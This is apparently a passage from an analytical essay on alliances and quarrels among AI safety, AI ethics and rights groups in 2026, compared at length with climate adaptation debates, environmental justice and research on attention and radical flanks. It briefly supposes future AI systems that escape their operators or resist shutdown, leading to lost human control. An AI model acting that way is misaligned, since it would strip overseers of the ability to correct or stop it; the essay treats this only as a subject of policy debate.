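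| Faith | 4 | Congress of Christian Leaders | 0 |
| Other | 17 | Parents RISE!, Institute for Family Studies | 2: education, environmental justice |

Some classifications are debatable. Encode, counted under safety, also campaigns on harm to children, and the Civilization Research Institute, counted under "other", studies catastrophic risks in general. Moving a few groups would not change the overall pattern. The September figures count fields of work, so a safety organisation could still have signed.

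Security is the community most clearly missing from these coalitions. Of the roughly 300 organisations, only two have cybersecurity in their names, a consultancy and an African-Asian council. One likely reason is that governments and companies already pay for protection against attackers, so security professionals have less need of petitions. Safety groups have instead joined with rights groups in these campaigns, although recent laws and declarations have often combined safety with security and left ethics out.

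The count of 14 also makes AI ethics look better represented than it was. Most of these organisations campaign on consumer rights, democracy or technology in general, and only two have AI in their names. The AI Now Institute, DAIR, the Algorithmic Justice League, Data & Society and AlgorithmWatch are missing from the full list. Their absence doesn't show that they refused, since they may not have been invited or had time to approve the text.

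Prominent individual signatories included Mike Kubzansky, the chief executive of Omidyar Network, and Meredith Whittaker, who had called existential risk a "ghost story" in 2023. She may still hold that view, since supporters did not have to accept every word of the declaration, and much of it fits her long-standing complaints about corporate power.

### A shared analysis or a list?

The declaration's preamble does offer a single explanation, which is that companies are in a "race to replace" people, first as companions and creators, then in most jobs and finally in positions of power. On this view, a chatbot that replaces a teenager's friends and a superintelligence that replaces governments are early and late stages of the same process. If that is right, parents and alignment researchers share a goal as well as an opponent.

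However, the supporters may not share this explanation. Only the institute's name appears under the preamble of the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), in the version dated to the New Orleans meeting. The signatories agree with "the spirit of" the principles that follow. Project Liberty Institute added that the provisions on liability and competition needed more work before they could become policy.

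A shared analysis should also help people choose when two demands conflict, because the 33 principles have no order of priority. For example, compulsory reviews before anyone develops a powerful system might protect the public, but they could favour the few companies that can afford them, and the declaration opposes monopolies. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, described a similar difficulty before an event in September, when she said that parents would not accept a bad AI law in return for a good law on children's online safety (Curi, 2026, *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*).

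The declaration is therefore closer to a list of principles than to a shared analysis. This isn't necessarily a fault, because some of the principles are the kind of agreement Stix and Maas recommended, in which groups support the same policy without having to agree on the reasons. For example, a rule that investigators must be able to find out why an AI system caused harm would help a borrower who was wrongly refused a loan as well as someone studying a loss of control over an AI system.

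A list of demands is risky because politicians can choose from it. A legislature could pass the off-switch and ignore the data rights, or the reverse, and claim to have listened. The September call reduces this risk because its signers want the moratorium to last until all five conditions are met. A government couldn't end it by satisfying only the safety groups or only the rights groups. However, this also makes governments much less likely to accept the whole package.

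People can also support that call for different reasons, because it defines frontier AI as advanced or autonomous models that could cause "severe or widespread harm to humans". A safety advocate will think of a model that escapes its operators, while a labour lawyer might think of software that thousands of employers use to reject applicants. Governments that adopted the moratorium would have to decide whether it covers both.

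Team Human's campaign *Keep Humans in Control of AI* mentions present harms but demands nothing specific about them. YouTube creators with over 300 million subscribers ask visitors how many scams, deepfakes and copies of artists' work they will put up with. The pledge visitors sign calls only for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The Center for AI Safety is to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. A slowdown might limit future deepfakes, but it wouldn't compensate artists whose work companies have already copied.

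### The quarrel over Anthropic

Safety groups were finding new allies but also arguing over how closely to work with AI companies. On 18 November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also criticised its decision in February to drop its commitments to pause on its own if necessary. The Next Web reported this in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), and the centre counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The head of Anthropic had signed the extinction statement that the centre published in 2023.

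Anthropic's founders have long argued that if others are going to build powerful AI anyway, it is better for developers who worry about safety to be among the leaders. Their critics reply that another strong competitor speeds up the race. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic over fears about safety, had already made his criticism public.

Other researchers would rather work inside the companies on stricter terms. In September more than 200 people signed a letter on the minimum conditions for "embedding" independent evaluators in AI companies. AI Safety Connect cites the letter to support a rule that auditors, not companies, should decide what to test and be free to publish the results. Someone could sign both this letter and the statement against Anthropic, since an unsafe company can still be worth inspecting.

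The signers of the statement against Anthropic included safety researchers such as Max Tegmark, but also accelerationists, whom Häggström had described as opponents of both safety and ethics. The psychologist Steven Pinker, a well-known sceptic about human extinction from AI, signed too. The number of signers is therefore a poor measure of how many safety researchers have turned against the company.

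### From Sanders to Bannon

The Future of Life Institute scheduled a "Pro-Human Assembly" for 15 September 2026. According to Curi's preview, the speakers were to include Coxon, Bannon, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn and the archbishop of San Francisco. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, wanted politicians to make safety "as important as innovation". On the same day, eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) described a debate that had "hardened into warring camps -- and a cautious middle".

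Such an alliance has an advantage because neither American party can easily dismiss a demand that Sanders and Bannon both support. Bannon can even sound like Sanders, as when he told Curi that "the Oligarchs" had lied about AI's dangers. *Views on AI aren't binary* had argued that a debate needs people who surprise their own side.

There are also good reasons to be uneasy about these alliances. An ethics researcher who lost a federal grant because it concerned diversity may not want to help restore the reputation of one of Trump's most prominent supporters. A coalition that needs both men has an incentive to avoid subjects they disagree on, such as discrimination. Curi considers it "far from settled" whether the alliances will affect policy.

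### Researchers who reject the premise

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna object instead that superintelligence is imaginary, so a demand to prohibit it repeats the companies' advertising, even if the campaigners want to restrain those companies. The AI Now Institute's complaint about talk of artificial general intelligence could also apply to campaigns against the technology.

The coalitions have not answered this objection, but some of their proposals avoid it. The declaration's principle of "capability honesty" would require companies to describe accurately what their systems can do, which should appeal to anyone who thinks companies exaggerate. The September call defines what it would stop without referring to superintelligence, so someone who expects AI to remain mediocre could support it because mediocre systems already do damage on a large scale.

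The communities also continue to write separate letters. Jason Pielemeier, who directs the Global Network Initiative, compared *Pacing the Frontier* and the letter on embedded evaluators with two letters from October 2026. One, on independent evaluation, had 141 signers. The other, on human rights, had 84, mostly from outside rich Western countries, and came from a project his organisation co-leads. He found that the letters shared broad concerns, including a need for independent oversight, but relatively few signers. He saw "a critical lack of stakeholder coordination" but also an opportunity for partnership.

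Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) urged Andy Burnham, the prime minister, to act on a parliamentary committee's report. British rights groups signed the letter that autumn. The committee had put equality and non-discrimination first among its principles, followed by privacy and the right to an effective remedy. The signers complained that the government had missed its November deadline for replying to the report.

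## Environmental policy: how comparable divisions played out

People who want the AI communities to stop quarrelling sometimes point to environmentalists as a model. In 2022 the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote in Vox that climate researchers who study the present effects of warming don't tend to condemn colleagues who study the distant ones. She thought AI research would be healthier if it were like that. According to *Can Humanity Survive AI*, people who worry about existential risk often use climate campaigning as an analogy. But environmentalists have had bitter disputes too, and researchers have had more time to study how those turned out.

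### Why adaptation looked like surrender

Climate policy has two main parts. Mitigation means cutting greenhouse gas emissions to limit warming. Adaptation means coping with warming, for example by building flood defences or planting drought-tolerant crops. A government can do both, but for much of the 1990s and 2000s many environmentalists thought that even discussing adaptation would weaken the case for mitigation.

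Al Gore gave the best-known version of this view in his 1992 book *Earth in the Balance*, shortly before he became American vice-president. He called the belief that people could adapt a "kind of laziness" and, according to The New Republic's *The Adaptation Generation*, feared that talk of adaptation would sound like a "soothing message of reassurance". Richard Klein of the Stockholm Environment Institute recalled in Pacific Standard's *Pushing Past the Taboo of Climate Adaptation* that nobody talked about adaptation because people thought it meant giving up on mitigation.

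The fear was reasonable, because voters who expect a sea wall to protect them may see less need for a carbon tax, and oil companies would have an incentive to encourage that view.

Pielke, Prins and colleagues (2007) made an environmental version of the distraction claim in *Climate change 2007*, a commentary in *Nature*. They argued that the preoccupation with emissions drew attention away from more important causes of harm. In the Philippines, they noted, officials had begun to worry about a sea that was rising by 1 to 3 millimetres a year, while groundwater pumping was causing the land to sink by several centimetres a year, and in places by more than ten. They also cited an estimate that the number of people at risk of malaria would double by 2080 even without climate change, which would add at most 7%.

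These figures show that emissions were not the main cause of some local dangers, but not that Philippine officials would have restricted the pumping if nobody had mentioned emissions. The distraction claim depends on that second point, and the AI version of the claim lacks equivalent evidence.

Pielke and colleagues thought the taboo on adaptation was ending, partly because any cut in emissions would take decades to affect the climate. Developing countries had also begun to demand help with the damage they already faced. In 2008 Al Gore told *The Economist* that he used to think adaptation "subtracted from our efforts on prevention" but had changed his mind (Pielke 2008, *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation*).

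### From the 1992 convention to the Paris Agreement

Environmentalists' distaste was one obstacle to adaptation, but Singh and Bose (2018), in *History and Politics of Climate Change Adaptation at the UNFCCC*, mainly blame rich countries' reluctance to pay. Discussing the cost of adapting raised the question of who had caused the warming, and rich countries did not want to accept liability. Singh and Bose worked for organisations that campaign on behalf of developing countries and wrote for a think tank those countries run, so they are hardly neutral, but the sequence of agreements fits their account.

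The UN's 1992 climate convention obliged developed countries to help vulnerable ones meet the costs of adaptation. Negotiators then spent years on the Kyoto Protocol, which was about emissions. In 2001, after a major scientific assessment had more clearly described the need to adapt, governments meeting in Marrakech created funds for adaptation and a programme for the poorest countries. In Bali in 2007 they made adaptation a separate pillar of the negotiations, and in Cancún in 2010 they gave it the same priority as mitigation. Developed countries still wanted the national plans under the 2015 Paris Agreement to cover only emissions. Developing countries resisted, and the agreement includes an article on adaptation and a global goal for it.

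Adaptation took 18 years, from 1992 to 2010, to gain formal equality with mitigation. Scientists' evidence helped, and so did the votes of the countries that needed money for adaptation. A developing country can block a UN climate agreement, but a job applicant rejected by software has no comparable power over an AI summit.

### Adaptation's quarter of the money

In the Paris Agreement, developed countries promised a "balance" between finance for mitigation and for adaptation, according to Carbon Brief's *Five charts which explain the gap in finance for climate adaptation*. They haven't achieved it. In 2024, they provided or mobilised $136.7 billion in climate finance for developing countries, of which $34.7 billion, or 25%, went to adaptation, Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024* reports. Nearly two thirds went to mitigation, according to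 the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026), and the rest served both purposes. Adaptation has also received 25% of the finance approved since 2003 by the specialised climate funds that Climate Funds Update (2026) tracks, and this share has barely changed in recent years.

Adaptation's share of climate finance has fallen since 2020, even though its funding has grown. In OECD figures, the share rose from 17% in 2016 to 34% in 2020, then dropped to about 25% in 2023 and 2024. Adaptation funding grew from roughly $29 billion in 2020 to $34.7 billion in 2024, but mitigation finance grew much faster. Funding for AI ethics may likewise have grown while its share fell during the boom in safety funding.

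Adaptation finance is still small next to the need. The UN Environment Programme estimates that developing countries will need about $305 billion a year by 2035. International public finance for adaptation was at most $31.7 billion in 2024, about $1 billion more than the year before, according to allAfrica (2026). Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026) reports that even tripling it would cover no more than 29% of the need. Governments called for such a tripling in 2025, but they didn't specify a starting figure and rich countries made no clear commitment, according to Climate Funds Update. At the UN climate talks in Antalya in November 2026, governments did not reach a decision on a proposed $120 billion target, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

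Mitigation would attract more private finance than adaptation even if nobody had ever thought of adaptation as surrender, because an investor can sell electricity from a solar farm but can rarely charge for the protection of a sea wall. The difference in funding is therefore not enough to conclude that mitigation took money from adaptation.

### Does hearing about adaptation weaken support for mitigation?

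Psychologists have tested Gore's original fear. In 2014, Laurel Evans, Taciano Milfont and Judy Lawrence reported that New Zealanders who had been thinking about how their own area could adapt became more willing to reduce emissions. A year later, Amanda Carrico and colleagues published two American experiments in which reading about adaptation didn't reduce support for mitigation.

Rachel Howell, Stuart Capstick and Lorraine Whitmarsh used a larger British sample in 2016. They gave each of 800 people one of four texts, which described either adaptation or mitigation and presented it as a job for either individuals or the government. On average, those who read about adaptation were no less favourable to mitigation than those who read about mitigation.

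One explanation is that a plan for raising the local sea wall makes warming seem real. A plan to protect water companies from AI-enabled hackers might likewise make dangerous AI more believable. But the climate experiments have the same limitation as the survey experiments on AI risk. Participants could support both policies without having to divide a budget between them, while a finance minister who builds the wall has less to spend on wind farms.

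### The letters to the Group of Ten

The environmental justice movement campaigns against the concentration of pollution in poor and non-white neighbourhoods. Its dispute with the large American conservation organisations was about who sets a movement's agenda and who gets its jobs and money. This makes it a closer parallel to the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety than the division over adaptation is.

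The organisations called themselves the Group of Ten and included the Sierra Club, the National Audubon Society and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC). In January 1990 the Gulf Coast Tenants Organization in Louisiana wrote to accuse them of racism in hiring. In March the SouthWest Organizing Project in New Mexico sent a longer letter with more than a hundred signers. The signers charged that the Group of Ten protected the environment at the expense of working people and people of colour, who had no part in the decisions. They also complained that the organisations took money from companies such as Exxon, Dow Chemical and Waste Management, some of them known polluters.

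Their main demand was that the Group of Ten stop operating in communities of colour within 60 days and stay out until leaders from those communities made up 35% to 40% of its staff.

The organisations didn't comply, but many responded. The heads of the Sierra Club and the NRDC attended the first national summit of environmental leaders of colour in Washington in October 1991, where delegates adopted 17 principles of environmental justice. In 1993 the NRDC hired Vernice Miller, a founder of a Harlem community group, to run a new environmental justice programme. The Sierra Club later paid organisers to work with residents of cities such as Detroit and Memphis.

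The changed agenda sometimes helped people directly. When a company wanted to build a uranium enrichment plant between two Black communities in northern Louisiana, lawyers from the Sierra Club Legal Defense Fund, another member of the Group of Ten, represented the residents. In 1997 a federal licensing board refused permission, partly because regulators had not properly investigated whether race had influenced the choice of site. The company gave up the following year. In this symbiosis, a large organisation's legal skill brought a traceable benefit to a campaign that local people had begun.

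Staff and money changed much less. In 2014 the sociologist Dorceta Taylor published a study of 293 American environmental organisations, government agencies and foundations. People of colour made up more than a third of the population but no more than 16% of staff in any of the three groups. That was less than half the share demanded in the New Mexico letter 24 years earlier. Taylor found more progress for women, but most of the women who benefited were white.

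The best evidence on funding concerns foundations rather than the Group of Ten itself. Sarah Hansen calculated in 2012 that the largest 2% of environmental organisations received more than half of all grants and donations. In 2020 Ana Baptista and Adrienne Perovich found that twelve large environmental funders had granted $1.34 billion in the American Midwest and the Gulf states over two years, about 1% of it to environmental justice organisations. A movement can evidently adopt another's principles without sharing its money, and AI ethics organisations might consider this when a better-funded partner invites them to join a coalition.

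### Carbon trading in California

The two sides also kept disagreeing about policy after the large organisations accepted environmental justice as a cause. In 2013 California began a carbon market, in which the state limits total emissions and companies trade permits to emit. Large organisations such as the Environmental Defense Fund supported it. Environmental justice groups had gone to court over the plan because a refinery could buy permits and keep polluting its neighbourhood. Carbon dioxide doesn't directly harm the neighbours, but the soot and other pollutants released with it do.

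Lara Cushing and colleagues seemed to confirm this fear in 2018. They found that 52% of the regulated facilities had increased their average emissions within the state after trading began, and that the facilities were disproportionately in disadvantaged areas. But the economy was growing in those years, and their study couldn't show what would have happened without the market. Danae Hernandez-Cortes and Kyle Meng later compared regulated facilities with similar unregulated ones and concluded that the market had narrowed the gap in air pollution between disadvantaged and other areas.

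The critics were therefore probably wrong about the market's average effect, though some neighbourhoods may still have ended up worse off. They were right that someone had to check, because a limit on a worldwide danger doesn't automatically protect the people who live next to the source. Similarly, a rule that stops a model from helping to build weapons could leave its treatment of job applicants unchanged.

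### The finite pool of worry

The "finite pool of worry" is the hypothesis that people can worry only so much, so when they worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. It grew out of work by the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, who proposed in 1991 that people have limited emotional resources for coping with bad events. Elke Weber applied the idea to climate change in 2006. She drew on a study of Argentine farmers, whose worry about politics fell as their worry about the climate rose, even though the political situation had not improved.

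COVID-19 was an unusually good test of the hypothesis because it was a new and frightening threat that arrived suddenly, for reasons unrelated to how people felt about the climate. If the hypothesis were right, worry about climate change should have fallen.

Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020. They found little sign that concern about climate change had declined, and respondents considered it a bigger threat than COVID-19. Because everyone lived through the pandemic, the study had no unaffected group for comparison. Concern might have risen without the virus, but the large fall that the hypothesis suggests did not happen.

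Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh drew the opposite conclusion from tweets posted between 2019 and 2021. When COVID-19 cases and deaths rose, people tweeted less about climate change, and their climate tweets contained less fear and anger. Smirnov and Hsieh considered this consistent with a finite pool of worry.

The results are compatible if worry and attention behave differently. Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues separated the two in a 2023 study using surveys from the United States, Italy and China and data on online discussions. They found evidence of a finite pool of attention. The pandemic displaced climate change as a topic, but people who worried more about COVID-19 also tended to worry more about the climate.

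This supports a narrower version of the distraction claim. Headlines about extinction could take up space that stories about wrongful arrests would have filled, even if no reader became less concerned about the arrests. That fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that such headlines didn't reduce concern about AI's immediate harms. The complaint about what regulators have time for could also still hold. But the competition for attention may be weaker within AI, because one story about AI can cover both extinction and discrimination, while the pandemic and the climate are separate subjects.

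### Radical flanks

An extreme group, which sociologists call a "radical flank", might also change how people see a moderate one. It could make the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or it could discredit the whole movement. Herbert Haines found evidence for the first effect in the 1980s, when he showed that outside donations to moderate American civil rights organisations had grown in the 1960s as more militant groups became prominent.

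In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two online experiments, with 2,772 participants in total, on how radical groups affect support for moderate ones. One experiment concerned animal rights and the other the climate. Participants read about a moderate group, always described the same way, and about a second group in the same movement whose aims and methods varied. They supported the moderate group more when the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property. Radical aims alone did not have this effect.

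A real protest gave a similar but weaker result. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues had 1,415 people surveyed before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and the increase was linked to greater awareness of Just Stop Oil. The study had no comparison group that hadn't heard of the protests, so other news could explain some of the change. Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff also found in 2020 that extreme tactics reduced support for the protesters' own movement.

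The experiments give little reason to expect that people who warn of extinction will act as a radical flank and make rules against biased software look modest. In the 2022 study, the effect depended on tactics, and although a worldwide pause is a radical aim, signing an open letter to call for one is a very conventional tactic. The effect may also depend on the public seeing both groups as parts of one movement, which many ethics researchers would deny. The idea fits better within AI safety, where activists who blockade a company's offices could make an organisation that lobbies for audits look moderate.

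### Testing the climate analogy

Piper's remark is mostly true of climate scientists because they share a causal model. Carbon dioxide traps heat, and the same emissions that worsen this summer's heatwave will help melt ice sheets centuries from now. So a researcher who measures heat deaths today supplies evidence to one who models a much hotter world. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews the research, covers near and distant effects in the same series of reports. Cutting emissions reduces both, though the benefits take time.

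The AI communities have no such model. Hiring software may discriminate because an employer's past decisions were unfair, and counting the applicants it wrongly rejected is little help in predicting whether a future system will resist shutdown. A badly specified objective could contribute to both problems. But someone can accept every finding in *Gender Shades* and still think, without contradicting themselves, that extinction from AI is a fantasy. It would be much harder to accept that emissions are causing today's heatwaves and deny that further emissions will cause worse ones.

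People who denied the threat of climate change mostly stood outside the environmental movement, and some took money from oil companies. Many of those who doubt existential risk from AI have spent their careers trying to reduce other harms from AI. The AI communities disagree among themselves about whether the existential risk is real, whereas environmentalists had largely agreed that climate change was a threat before they argued about adaptation.

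*Notes from the other existential risk*, by a climate campaigner who compares the two movements, lists further differences. AI may be easier to control because only a handful of companies build frontier models, while billions of people and businesses emit greenhouse gases. But it is harder to argue for restraint in AI, because people expect it to bring benefits, such as a cure for cancer, that they never expected from fossil fuels.

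AI safety and environmentalism also differ in their relation to industry. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* jokingly imagines oil companies and environmental activists as one community whose members go to the same parties, and says AI safety works this way, with two of its largest teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. These ties give ethics researchers a reason to be suspicious of AI safety researchers, a kind of suspicion few climate scientists have had to face. But the contrast is not complete, since the letters of 1990 accused conservation organisations of taking polluters' money.

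The analogy works better for policy than for science. In both the climate and AI debates, people feared that one message would weaken another, but experiments mostly failed to find this effect in individuals. The side focused on preventing a worldwide danger also got most of the money in both fields. Climate negotiators agreed on the cause of warming and promised in writing to balance funding between mitigation and adaptation, yet adaptation still gets a quarter of the finance. AI safety and AI ethics researchers would probably still argue over budgets even if they agreed about existential risk.

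*Notes from the other existential risk* draws the more hopeful lesson that prevention and adaptation should not have been rivals. It quotes researchers at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, who urge society to adapt to advanced AI because dangerous uses become harder to prevent as more developers can build such systems. Adaptation would include protecting hospitals from AI-enabled attacks, and might include giving people a quick way to challenge automated decisions. All three communities could support such work for their own reasons.

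Adaptation is more limited in AI than in climate policy. Warming is gradual, so a country that fails to prevent two degrees of it can still prepare for the effects and try to prevent a third. If people permanently lost control of AI, they might have no later chance to adapt. A safety researcher who believes this has a better reason to put prevention first than Gore had in 1992, but an ethics researcher who doubts it will see that priority as the same neglect of people who need help now.
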